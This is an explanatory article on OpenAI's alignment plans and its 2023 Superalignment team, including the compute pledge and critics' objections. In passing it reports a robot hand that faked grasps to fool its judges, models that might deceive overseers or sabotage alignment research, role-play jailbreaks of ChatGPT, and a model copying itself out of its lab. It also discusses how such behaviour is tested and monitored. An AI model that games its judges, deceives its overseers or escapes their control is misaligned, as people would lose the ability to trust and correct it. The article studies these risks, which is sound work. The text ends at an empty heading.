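# OpenAI's Superalignment announcement of July 2023: the four-year goal and the 20% compute pledge

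## What was OpenAI's alignment plan before 2023?

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans do what people intend, and OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to the work. Leike and colleagues had already published most of the technical plan during 2022, and parts of it date from 2018, when Leike worked at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory.

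Alignment means making an AI system do what the people responsible for it intend. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is an AI system much smarter than humans. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. In 2022 OpenAI wrote mainly about aligning AGI, and a year later it raised the target to superintelligence.

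Alignment in this sense does not settle whose intentions an AI system should follow. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) acknowledged that this question is important but treated it as out of scope, and OpenAI did the same in 2022.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that human judges rate highly. It can teach a task that is easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do one without programming the goal. The robot began by moving at random. Occasionally, a person watched two short clips of it and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The software fitted a scoring rule, called a reward function, to those picks, and the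 robot practised by trial and error to raise its score while the person kept judging new pairs of clips. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 picks, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. GPT-3 had been trained to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what a user asks. So about 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Then the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the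 result InstructGPT.

A weakness of RLHF was already visible in 2017. Training pushes a model towards whatever the judges rate highly, which is nearly the same as pushing it towards good work as long as the judges can tell good work from bad. In one of the 2017 experiments, the judges couldn't tell whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges gauge depth.

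That repair depended on somebody noticing that the hand was empty. With a long scientific paper or a large codebase, people may miss the error, and a model in training could learn to tell its judges what they want to hear. InstructGPT showed a mild form of the problem. When the researchers asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, instead of saying that the pumpkin would most likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came partly from their instructions, which told the contractors to reward epistemic humility.

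### The post of August 2022

OpenAI set out its plan in *Our approach to alignment research*, a short blog post published on 24 August 2022 by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. The plan had three parts: train AI systems with human feedback, train AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and train AI systems to do alignment research. OpenAI would take an experimental approach throughout, trying to align its most capable models, finding out where the techniques failed, and improving them. Leike, Schulman and Wu thought they could probably build systems aligned well enough to advance alignment research, even without fundamentally new ideas.

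OpenAI's example of training with human feedback was InstructGPT, which people preferred to a model 100 times larger. Fine-tuning it took less than 2% of the compute used in GPT-3's original training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback, or roughly a year's work for ten people.

These figures seem to belong to two different models. The model that beat one 100 times its size was the smallest InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3's 175 billion. The 2% figure fits the largest InstructGPT, which took 60 petaflop/s-days to train by reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. The mismatch barely weakens OpenAI's case, because the smallest model must have taken even less compute to train, and the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT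 to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time.

The more serious reservation about the contractors' judgments is that, as OpenAI conceded, most of what its customers asked for was not very hard for humans to supervise, and its models were not smarter than humans. InstructGPT was good evidence that RLHF works where people can check the answers. OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be sufficient for AGI, and it admitted that InstructGPT still failed at some simple instructions and was not always truthful.

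OpenAI's main approach to work that people cannot check alone was to have AI help them evaluate it. The approach came from the 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues, who called it recursive reward modeling. You train one system with ordinary human feedback on a task that people can judge. You then use that system to help people judge a harder task, and train a second system on their assisted feedback. The second system helps with a still harder task, and so on. One of the paper's examples was a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading and grading every draft would take a person far too long, so helper systems summarise the plot, check the spelling and track how the characters develop, and the person uses this help to grade the novel. The method relies on the claim that judging work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues also raised, but did not settle, the question of whether small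 mistakes by the helpers grow larger over successive rounds.

By 2022 OpenAI had tried one step of this. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in summaries of short texts. One text in their data is a story about a quiet king who turns out, in its last words, to be "Minecraft Steve". The summary gives the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should have mentioned a video game. People who were shown such critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They also found the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to be deliberately misleading.

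The result is real but modest. Most of the texts ran to less than about 1,500 words, so a patient reader could have checked the summaries without help. The misleading summaries also came from human writers rather than from a model that had learned to fool its judges. Saunders and colleagues also compared how well their models could detect flaws in an answer with how well they could describe those flaws, and found no clear sign that the gap was closing as models grew. That gap matters a good deal for OpenAI's purpose because a model that detects an error but can't explain it doesn't help the person grading the answer.

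### Handing over the research

OpenAI planned to build and align an AI system that could make faster and better progress on alignment research than humans can. This was a more modest goal than solving alignment directly. OpenAI wrote that there was "no known indefinitely scalable solution", meaning one that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was likely to be very difficult. It also expected new problems to arise, including some that nobody had foreseen. The system would take over more and more of the research while humans spent their time reviewing its work, and each generation of systems would help align the next.

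Leike had made this argument five months earlier, in a March 2022 essay about what he called a minimal viable product for alignment. In the software business, the term means the simplest version of a product that does its job. Leike reasoned that humanity can solve only a tiny share of all problems, and that a once-and-for-all solution to alignment may or may not be among them. Building a system that speeds up alignment research is a more modest goal, and the system can help find a full solution if one exists. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because software works faster than people and can try many things in parallel. Leike asked readers to imagine the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model, and then the best of a million.

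He also had a practical reason. He thought the field had more promising projects than people to work on them, and that automation would let an organisation make progress on alignment by spending money on compute. This makes the compute pledge in the 2023 announcement less surprising.

Parts of the idea date back to at least 2018, when Leike and colleagues were already aiming for a "minimal viable product", though they meant a method good enough to align AI agents in practice. In the same paper, they suggested that systems trained to imitate people might act as research assistants on other alignment work. They also described a system that runs experiments and writes a paper about them, with a second system to check the experiments and review the paper. The research assistant became the goal only in 2022.

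This part of the plan also had the least evidence behind it, as OpenAI had no experiment to report. Leike's essay suggested that code-writing models could take over some of his team's daily work, and that a language model could be trained on alignment papers and discussions to suggest ideas. The August post named future versions of InstructGPT, the web-browsing WebGPT and the code-writing Codex as a possible foundation, but said the current versions were not yet capable enough. The post argued that language models were suitable because they absorb a great deal about human values from their training text and, in their basic form, do not pursue goals of their own in the world. It added that a lot of alignment research consists of writing and coding, which a model can do without unrestricted access to the internet.

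### What the authors admitted

The post ends with a list of limitations. The last and most serious is that even the least capable model able to contribute to alignment research "might already be too dangerous" unless it had been properly aligned first.

The plan depended on there being some level of ability at which a system is good enough to do useful alignment research and still safe enough to use while its alignment is imperfect. If systems became dangerous before they became useful for this research, OpenAI would have to solve alignment before it could build the system meant to solve it. OpenAI expected such a level to exist because a system for alignment research could be "narrower" than a general-purpose one and so easier to align. OpenAI had no measurements to support this, and it is hard to see how it could have had any in 2022.

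They also conceded that the plan gave too little weight to robustness (whether a model keeps behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside it). They said OpenAI was "underinvested" in both and asked people with the right background to apply for jobs. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an outside survey of the field, put OpenAI at 100 researchers on capabilities and 30 on alignment. Neglecting interpretability is a particular problem for this plan, because people who judge a system only by its outputs can be fooled, as they were by the robot hand, and looking inside the system is one of the few independent checks they could make.

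OpenAI also acknowledged that an AI assistant that helps with evaluation can amplify its own subtle biases and weaknesses, since its judgments feed into the training of other systems. It expected a fairly continuous transition from models like InstructGPT to AGI, but wrote that AGI might pose very different problems and that a sharp break could make most of what it had learned by 2022 useless. It added that the hardest part of alignment might have nothing to do with getting the training signal right, the focus of most of the plan.

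The list omits a worry that Leike had raised in his March essay. Day to day, experimental alignment research looks a lot like ordinary machine-learning research, so a system that can automate alignment research may well automate machine-learning research too, and speed up AI in general more than it speeds up alignment. Leike replied in the essay that machine-learning research would probably be automated anyway, in which case working on an automated alignment researcher would not change the overall pace.

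### The response from Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known reaction came around the start of December 2022 from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote it up in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan, which they described as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it. They argued that writing a plan forces an organisation to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where other people can find inconsistencies and the organisation can notice when new information has made the assumptions outdated.

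They then challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had one, even in secret. Soares guessed that people at both had plans, or parts of plans, that the companies had not agreed on. Bensinger noted that nobody had shown a draft to any of the labs, so all this could be wrong.

Readers were also challenged to write down their own objections to OpenAI's plan before Yudkowsky and Soares published theirs. Several people did, and *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* took about a week to write. One commenter, after two hours' work, summarized the plan as "Let's first build an AI to make us smarter, and then try again," and complained that OpenAI had built critical assumptions into it without saying how it would find out if they were false, or what it would do then. Another asked what MIRI's own plan was, and a MIRI staff member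 replied that it did not have one at the time.

Leike also replied in the comments, where he thanked the critics and asked for more criticism. He mentioned a longer defence he had just written, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), but said he did not expect it to persuade most people there.

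## What did the July 2023 announcement promise, and how were the promises received?

In the announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence "seems far off now" but could arrive "this decade", and that it could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction. They gave no probabilities. In a footnote, they explained that OpenAI was now talking about superintelligence instead of AGI because it was very unsure how fast the technology would develop, so it chose the harder target.

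On LessWrong, a forum whose members have worried about AI for years, one reader of *Introducing Superalignment* thought "this decade" was surprisingly soon for superintelligence to arrive. Another guessed that most people on the forum already saw at least an 8% chance of it arriving within ten years.

OpenAI had also become blunter about its existing methods. In 2022 it did not expect RLHF to be enough for AGI. In the announcement, Leike and Sutskever wrote that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", because people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They added in a footnote that other assumptions could fail too. For example, models might behave worse in real use than in training, or learn to notice and undermine the supervision.

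### What would count as solving the problem

OpenAI aimed to solve the "core technical challenges" of superintelligence alignment in four years. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk, Leike said this meant working out, in general, how to align a superintelligence with a set of human values. He was picturing a system vastly smarter than humans that could think faster and run as many cooperating copies. As in his earlier work, he left the choice of values to others.

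The announced four-year goal is much bigger than building an automated alignment researcher. One LessWrong commenter reported hearing from an OpenAI insider that the automated researcher was the real four-year target. That report is second-hand and anonymous, and Leike contradicted it on the record. He told Filan that the automated researcher was only a means to solving the rest of the problem, which the team intended to do within the same four years.

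OpenAI also gave a test for success, although only in a footnote. It would have to persuade "the machine learning and safety community" that the problem was solved before calling it solved. This is a demanding standard, since OpenAI's own judgment would not be enough to meet it. Leike told Filan that people easily convince themselves of whatever they have an incentive to believe, and that he also wanted independent assessment.

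But OpenAI did not say who belongs to this community or how many of its members have to agree. In 2023 its members disagreed widely even about how hard alignment is, as Leike acknowledged. OpenAI also hoped that if it did not reach very high confidence in its solutions, its findings would still help people plan.

### Why four years

Four years from the announcement is July 2027, and Leike spoke of "mid-2027". In August 2023 Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked him on a listener's behalf whether he expected AGI around then. Leike gave no date. He said that nobody really knew how much time there was, and that he wanted to solve the problem before anyone needed the solution. He thought four years was a middle ground, ambitious but still achievable for the team.

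Leike gave Filan a rough schedule. By mid-2025 the team should have a good sense of which techniques would align the automated researcher, leaving mostly engineering work. By mid-2026 the automated researcher should be mostly finished. That leaves about a year to align superintelligence, which is very little time unless automated research is as fast as Leike hoped.

The schedule also depended on how quickly AI improved. Leike's team had tried GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, on alignment research tasks and found it "just not very useful". If better models came late, the project would take longer, though the problem would be less urgent. The team would have to change its plan if superintelligence looked likely to come early.

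Filan then asked about a scenario in which the models are good enough by 2027 but the alignment techniques aren't. Leike replied that OpenAI would have to tell the public it had missed its goal. Its next steps would depend on the state of the world and whether it could somehow get more time. He admitted that this was "a pretty high-level answer".

### The team

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made superintelligence alignment his core research focus, which raised the standing of the work. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from earlier in 2023, had counted about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, out of roughly 400 people at the company, and remarked that they were not OpenAI's most legendary researchers.

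That small group, called scalable alignment, was half of OpenAI's previous alignment team. The other half, called practical alignment, had worked on the company's current models, especially GPT-4. After ChatGPT succeeded, this work spread to many other teams and, by Leike's estimate, came to involve more than a hundred people. The scalable alignment group became Superalignment and was joined by researchers from elsewhere in OpenAI. Leike told Filan in July 2023 that the new team had about 20 people. He expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year and probably no more than 100 at any point in the four years, because most of the growth was supposed to come from running many copies of the automated researcher.

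OpenAI especially wanted to hire machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, because it considered superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, objected in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023) that the problem needs many disciplines. Leike replied under the post that his own statement had been too strong and that he regretted it, though he still thought some of the core difficulties were machine learning problems.

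OpenAI also promised to share the results broadly and saw helping to make other companies' models safe as an important part of the work.

### What the 20% meant

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superintelligence alignment, for use over the next four years. Leike told both interviewers that "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI had access to in July 2023 plus everything it had already ordered, but not later orders. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the proportion at 20% as new compute came in, Leike said it depended how things went. The work might need much less than the pledged amount, or it might need more, in which case the team would have to ask for it. OpenAI did not publish the total, so nobody outside the company could calculate the size of the pledge.

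OpenAI described its work on the safety of current models, and on risks such as misuse and disinformation, as separate from the new team's work. So, on a natural reading, compute used to make ChatGPT better behaved would not count towards the 20%.

The post was less clear about who would get the compute. At the top, OpenAI introduced the new team and the 20% in one sentence, as parts of the same effort, and many readers concluded that the team would receive all of it. Further down, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". Leike told Wiblin more explicitly that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, Superalignment might develop a method, and another team better at scaling things up might then use much of the compute on it.

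People soon dropped these qualifications when describing the pledge. *AISN 14*, a newsletter from the non-profit research group Center for AI Safety, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", leaving out both "secured to date" and the other teams. Even Nat McAleese, a member of the team, tweeted about 20% of all OpenAI's compute and how many chips per person that came to.

The pledge is vaguest about the period it covers. OpenAI might have been promising a fifth of its chips' yearly computing capacity in each of the four years, or a fifth of one year's capacity spread over all four. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article mainly about how little of the compute the team received, quoted a source familiar with the team's work who said nobody had ever told the team which it was. The source could imagine 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1%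 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

The difference is large. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured in 2023 provides 100 units of computing a year, and that the company's total then triples every year. Tripling is realistic for at least part of the period, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's data centre capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. The table shows the share of the company's computing that would go to superintelligence alignment.

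| Computing for alignment | Year 1 (total 100) | Year 2 (total 300) | Year 3 (total 900) | Year 4 (total 2,700) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 units | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Even if OpenAI provided 20 units every year, alignment would get a fifth of the company's compute only in the first year, and 2% over the whole period. If it provided 20 units in total, alignment would get 0.5%. And if OpenAI could provide most of the compute at the end, it could provide almost none until mid-2026 without breaking its promise.

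The team had an innocent reason to use the compute late, though. Leike told Wiblin that no existing alignment method was ready to run at scale, and that the obvious time to use a huge amount of compute was once there was an automated researcher to run on it. He told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do on how to use the compute wisely.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, wrote in 2024 that the pledged compute "may be quite little in 2027" and that he was confused about why people thought it was a big commitment. One of Wiblin's listeners had raised a similar worry in 2023, asking whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much more than its investment in alignment. Leike thought this was the wrong comparison and instead compared the pledge with earlier investments in alignment, over which it was an increase of much more than three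 times.

Leike and Stein-Perlman could both be right, since an amount of compute that is enormous for a small field can still be a tiny share of a fast-growing company's compute. But the listener's question was fair, because if alignment has to keep pace with capabilities, it matters how fast both are growing.

Leike told Filan that OpenAI chose 20% because the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious, but a much larger one might have made people doubt that OpenAI could keep the promise and still train leading models.

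### How people reacted to the resources

Leike called the pledge the largest investment in alignment ever made and said it was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total. He gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because the field was tiny. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cited an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers worldwide. The Center for AI Safety agreed that no leading AI company or government had made a larger single commitment to AI safety research. It warned that the pledge might still not be enough, since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had suggested that AI companies put about half their resources into safety.

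Mowshowitz was deeply sceptical of the technical plan but delighted with the resources, which he called "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower". He pointed out that "to date" meant 20% of the compute secured so far, not 20% of future compute, but he still thought the amount was far more than anyone had expected. The blog Astral Codex Ten took the pledge as strong evidence that OpenAI cared about alignment, because a company wouldn't find it worth committing that much compute just to appear concerned.

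Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduced. He argued that companies need to steer their models better to sell them, so spending on alignment makes commercial sense and is not much evidence of good intentions. He was willing to bet that the team's work would look economically useful almost immediately. Leike replied that some of it would, such as using AI to help people judge AI outputs, but that most of it, including interpretability, probably wouldn't.

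Leike's comments to Filan supported Habryka's point about RLHF. Leike said that RLHF had made models much more valuable commercially, and that this made alignment research more attractive to AI companies. So the pledge was good evidence of concern about superintelligence only if OpenAI spent the compute on problems its products did not yet have.

Other critics thought talk of extinction distracted from the harm AI was already doing. On the day of the announcement, the news site Semafor published a roundup, *What experts make of OpenAI's efforts to tackle 'superintelligence'* (Capelouto, 2023), that quoted two of them from earlier articles about AI risk in general. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, had argued that warnings about future superintelligence draw attention away from the need to regulate current systems. Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at UMass Boston,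 thought AI was unlikely to end human life but worried that it could erode abilities and experiences that people consider essential to being human.

OpenAI said the new team was in addition to its existing safety work, which partly addresses the fear that it would neglect present harms. This does not address Aitken's concern about what the public and regulators were paying attention to.

### How people reacted to the deadline

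Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur, at first called the announcement "awesome". He noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to set a standard it could be accused of failing to meet. Later in July he published an opinion piece in The Information headlined "OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead".

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted a binding commitment that OpenAI would abandon capabilities research if it had not solved alignment within four years, and Shapira agreed that this was the obvious next step. Mowshowitz would have welcomed a commitment to halt, but he worried that a binding one would give the company another reason to fool itself into thinking the team had succeeded. He also thought that a company with a team for aligning superintelligence would presumably not build superintelligence until the team had succeeded. That inference is generous, because OpenAI had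 promised nothing about what would happen to its other research if the deadline passed without a solution.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the idea of solving alignment at all, let alone in four years. He argued that nobody solves the safety of cars or turbojets once and for all, and that engineers instead keep refining them. The Center for AI Safety likewise warned that alignment might need constant vigilance rather than a single solution.

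Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put the chance that the team would judge itself successful at about 15%. Mowshowitz thought a real 15% chance would be wonderful. He still bet against success, partly because he trusted the team not to fool itself. He also didn't mind if the work took six years instead of four.

Yudkowsky asked Leike how the team would tell if it was failing, or not making progress fast enough. Leike replied that the team would measure progress on the separate parts of its research, see how well aligning GPT-5 went, and watch how quickly the technology developed. Mowshowitz thought that relying on GPT-5 would be "fatal", because a method can work on a current model and fail on a much smarter one. Leike conceded that aligning GPT-5 would not amount to aligning superintelligence, but replied that the team's methods had to start working on some model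 before the automated researcher existed, and that GPT-5 was a good candidate.

This is a reasonable defence of testing on GPT-5, but it answers only part of Yudkowsky's question. Leike named things the team would measure, but he didn't name any result that would lead the team to conclude the plan was failing.

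## How was the automated alignment researcher meant to work, and what were the objections?

OpenAI planned to build a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of compute, and use its work to align superintelligence step by step.

Leike told Filan that he expected AI to take over the research task by task, not person by person. Some tasks are ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as coding an experiment, running it and reading the results. He thought other people would automate those anyway. The rest are particular to alignment, such as choosing the next experiment when even experts disagree about the best direction. If AI did 99% of the tasks, human researchers could do about 100 times as much work.

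He also thought the system would not need long-term goals of its own. People would give it small, self-contained tasks and piece the results together. Filan objected that choosing a good next experiment requires knowing the big picture. Leike answered that people could include the big picture in the prompt and judge each suggestion immediately, instead of waiting years for the project's results. A system trained this way might be less capable than one trained on final results, but it would only have to be useful to OpenAI, not compete in a market.

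Leike's main worry was that an AI system might do the research in bad faith, for example by recommending a training technique that looks sound but gives more power to that system or a later one. He told Wiblin that an AI that wants to help and one that only pretends to will look exactly the same while people are watching.

### One proposal, followed through the plan

An AI system might propose a new way to train language models and supply the code and experimental results. Leike gave Wiblin a similar example, in which an AI writes an alignment paper and its readers might miss the flaws. He noted that human scientists have sometimes got away with fake research for decades.

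OpenAI first had to train the system to write good proposals and not just convincing ones. It planned to do this through scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI outputs. In the simplest version, a second model criticises the proposal, for example by pointing to a line of code that silently drops failed runs from the average. A person can easily check that line but would struggle to find it among thousands.

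Leike wanted to test whether the critic helps by planting flaws, as in the 2022 experiments with summaries. This works even when nobody knows whether the original proposal is right, because the researchers know which version they made worse. He preferred it to asking alignment experts, who are few, expensive and often disagree. He also hoped it would give some protection against sabotage. If one copy of a model can hide a flaw in the code, another copy should be able to recognise it, and the researchers can measure whether that copy reports the flaw.

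Filan objected that if people reward critiques that sound right, the critic may learn to write impressive critiques instead of true ones. Leike agreed that this was a valid concern and said it was one of the main questions the team had to answer by experiment.

Even with help, people cannot check everything, so OpenAI added research on generalization, which is how a model behaves on tasks unlike those on which people supervised it. Leike had originally wanted to avoid relying on generalization by checking a random sample of the system's work, so that the checked and unchecked tasks were of the same kind. By 2023 he thought it might be possible to understand generalization well enough to use it. But a model corrected for its bugs could learn to avoid all bugs or only those that humans find, because both behaviors fit the training data.

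The team studied this by labelling questions "easy" if a small model got them right, training a large model only on those, and measuring how well it did on the hard ones. This work led to the team's paper on weak-to-strong generalization. In the example, the hope is that a model trained on proposals people can judge confidently will apply the same standard to proposals they can't. The evidence at the time was mixed. InstructGPT was trained almost entirely in English but also followed instructions in German, though it sometimes answered in English. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to refuse to help with crimes, would often help if the user asked it to play a role. Leike said nobody knew why.

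Researchers next validate the trained system using methods they have kept out of its training. They search automatically for inputs that make it misbehave. They also look inside it, for example for signs that it had recognised the flaw in its own proposal. Leike told Wiblin that researchers have a perfect brain scanner for neural networks, since they can measure and change every value inside one. Understanding the measurements is much harder. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation of what activates each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. OpenAI scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity on new text. One neuron responded to text about Canada, but most explanations were poor, partly because a single neuron often responds to several different things. Leike considered interpretability neither necessary nor sufficient for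 alignment, though he thought it would be crazy not to try it.

Finally, the team would test its checks by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether they caught it. If the model passed, the checks would not be good enough. In the example, researchers could train a model to slip a harmless flaw into its proposals. Leike suggested a model that tries to get a person to say a certain catchphrase, or to run a command that does nothing. He compared this to hiring someone to break into your building and shake your hand.

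These additions filled several of the gaps that OpenAI had admitted in 2022. Robustness and interpretability, in which it had been "underinvested", became the core of validation. Generalization and adversarial testing addressed the possibility that the hardest part of alignment lies outside the training signal. The most serious gap remained, because even the least capable useful system might already be too dangerous. Leike proposed measuring how good models were at lying consistently, or at copying themselves out of OpenAI's computers, and comparing this with how much they helped with alignment research. OpenAI would then know whether there was a safe period in which to use such a system, but the measurements could not guarantee one.

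Mowshowitz doubted that passing the tests would mean much, because developers who keep changing a model until the interpretability tools find nothing wrong may end up with a model whose problems the tools can't see. Leike replied in a long comment, which Mowshowitz printed with his own answers in *AI #21*, an issue of his newsletter. Leike argued that the danger depends on how much information flows from the tests back to the developers. If they can submit only one model a week and learn only whether it passed, they gain at most one bit of information a week. Mowshowitz thought this was exactly the right way to look at it, but he expected developers to be strongly tempted to ask for more detail. He also accepted that AI would probably be good at detecting the kinds of deception researchers had trained it to detect, but he worried about deception nobody had anticipated.

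### From human level to superintelligence

Leike expected the automated researcher to start by working out how to align the next generation of models, which he called "GPT-N+1", rather than superintelligence itself. People would review and publish its results. That generation would then help align the one after it. He didn't know what methods would eventually work on superintelligence, but he thought they would look quite different from those of 2023 and might include mathematical guarantees.

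Using AI to solve a problem that AI creates can sound circular, so Leike compared it to building the first compiler, a program that translates code people write into instructions a machine can run. You write a minimal compiler directly in machine instructions, then use it to translate a better one written mostly in a programming language, because nobody would write a full-featured modern compiler in machine instructions.

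Mowshowitz accepted the comparison but pointed out that people still have to write the new compiler and trust the old one, which might contain a backdoor that it passes on to its successors. The comparison shows that the strategy isn't circular. It is weaker evidence that the strategy is safe, because programmers can test a compiler on programs whose correct results they already know, and alignment researchers have few tests like that.

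Despite the objections, Leike told Filan he saw an 85% chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. This estimate did not depend on meeting the four-year deadline.

### Building the thing it was meant to make safe

Mowshowitz thought a human-level alignment researcher sounded like an AGI that could also do research on making AI more capable. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, summarised the plan as "build AGI in 4 years and then tell it to solve alignment".

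Leike replied that his team was not trying to teach AI to do research. He expected that to happen anyway, as he had in March 2022, and saw the team's job as making such a system trustworthy when it arrived. Mowshowitz called this "a huge positive update" and said that essentially everyone he knew had understood the plan differently. OpenAI had written that its goal was to build the researcher, which likely explains the misunderstanding.

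Leike's reply is a good defence of the team but a weaker one of the company, because other people at OpenAI were working hard on more capable models. Leike also accepted that automated research would speed up capabilities work as well as alignment work. He argued to Filan that if both received equal help, alignment would gain more, because it had far fewer people to start with. And since a large new model takes months to train, alignment researchers would have some time to use the current one before a more capable one replaced it.

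The assumption of equal benefit is doubtful, though. One LessWrong commenter later argued that capabilities research may be easier to automate, since companies can measure its success by revenue, while assessing progress on alignment depends on fallible human judgment. Companies can also try again after failing to make AI more capable, but they may not be able to after failing to align it.

Mowshowitz also questioned whether AI would ever be at "human level" in a useful sense. Leike thought language models were moving fairly slowly through the human range. He put GPT-4 at about the level of a well-read undergraduate, better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research. Mowshowitz worried that by the time a model had no weaknesses that held the research back, it would be far beyond humans at everything else.

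### Errors passed down the line

If people align one AI system, which aligns a second, which aligns a third, small errors could build up at each step. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was assuming that "good enough" alignment at human level could become better alignment later, and he did not see how.

Leike answered that people would still do the aligning, rather than each system aligning the next. Suppose that people train a model with RLHF and it suggests an improvement to RLHF that reduces made-up answers. They can then retrain the same model with the better technique. The retrained model doesn't inherit the old one's faults, because people took only an idea from the old model.

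Mowshowitz called this a "great point", but he noted that it brings back the problem the chain was meant to solve. A chain keeps the gap between each system and its supervisor small. If humans align every generation themselves, the gap grows each time, and they may not understand what is going on. Retraining also protects only against faults in the old model, so people still have to find any hidden flaw in the technique it suggests.

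### Whether judging is easier than doing

The plan therefore depends heavily on people's ability to tell good research from bad. In his December 2022 essay, Leike gave five reasons for optimism, including that evaluation is easier than generation. Many problems in computer science have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check. It is easier to choose a good smartphone than to make one, and reviewing a paper takes far less time than writing it.

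Mowshowitz was not convinced by most of these examples. He argued that much of the time spent on a paper goes on things other than thinking, so comparing hours is misleading. Painting a house may take 20 hours and judging the colour 20 seconds, but only because painting is slow. It may also be easier to grow an apple than to find out how eating it affects your health. Leike had cited reviewers agreeing 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, a rate Mowshowitz thought was terrible. When two reviewers disagree, one must be wrong, so at that rate at least 11.5% of the verdicts are wrong.

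Mowshowitz and Leike came closest to agreement over chess. Mowshowitz said that judging a position takes nearly the same skill as playing well. Leike accepted this but replied that anyone who knows the rules can tell who has won. Some alignment research also produces results that are easy to check. Leike's essay described a then hypothetical AI system that proves theorems, whose proofs a simple program can check. Mowshowitz agreed that such a system could be both safe and useful, but did not think it was the human-level researcher that OpenAI had in mind.

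In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested a way to use this difference. He distinguished empirical alignment research, which relies on experiments, from conceptual research, which relies more on argument. AI could first do a huge amount of empirical research, and people could use the results to automate the conceptual research more safely. Carlsmith thought this had a real chance of working, but he also found failure "unfortunately plausible".

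Deception makes evaluation even harder. Mowshowitz argued that even if 99% of judgments are easy, a deceptive system would cause trouble in the 1% that are hard. In a related objection to *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's March 2022 essay, a commenter had argued that selecting the proposals that look promising to human reviewers also selects the ones that fool them.

Leike had argued in that essay that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI help, they won't recognise good proposals from human researchers either. This is true, but a human researcher's mistakes are less dangerous in one respect, because the researcher hasn't been trained on a vast number of attempts to win a reviewer's approval. Evaluating alignment research may well be easier than producing it in most cases and still fail in the cases that matter most.

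### Debate and the choice of what to judge

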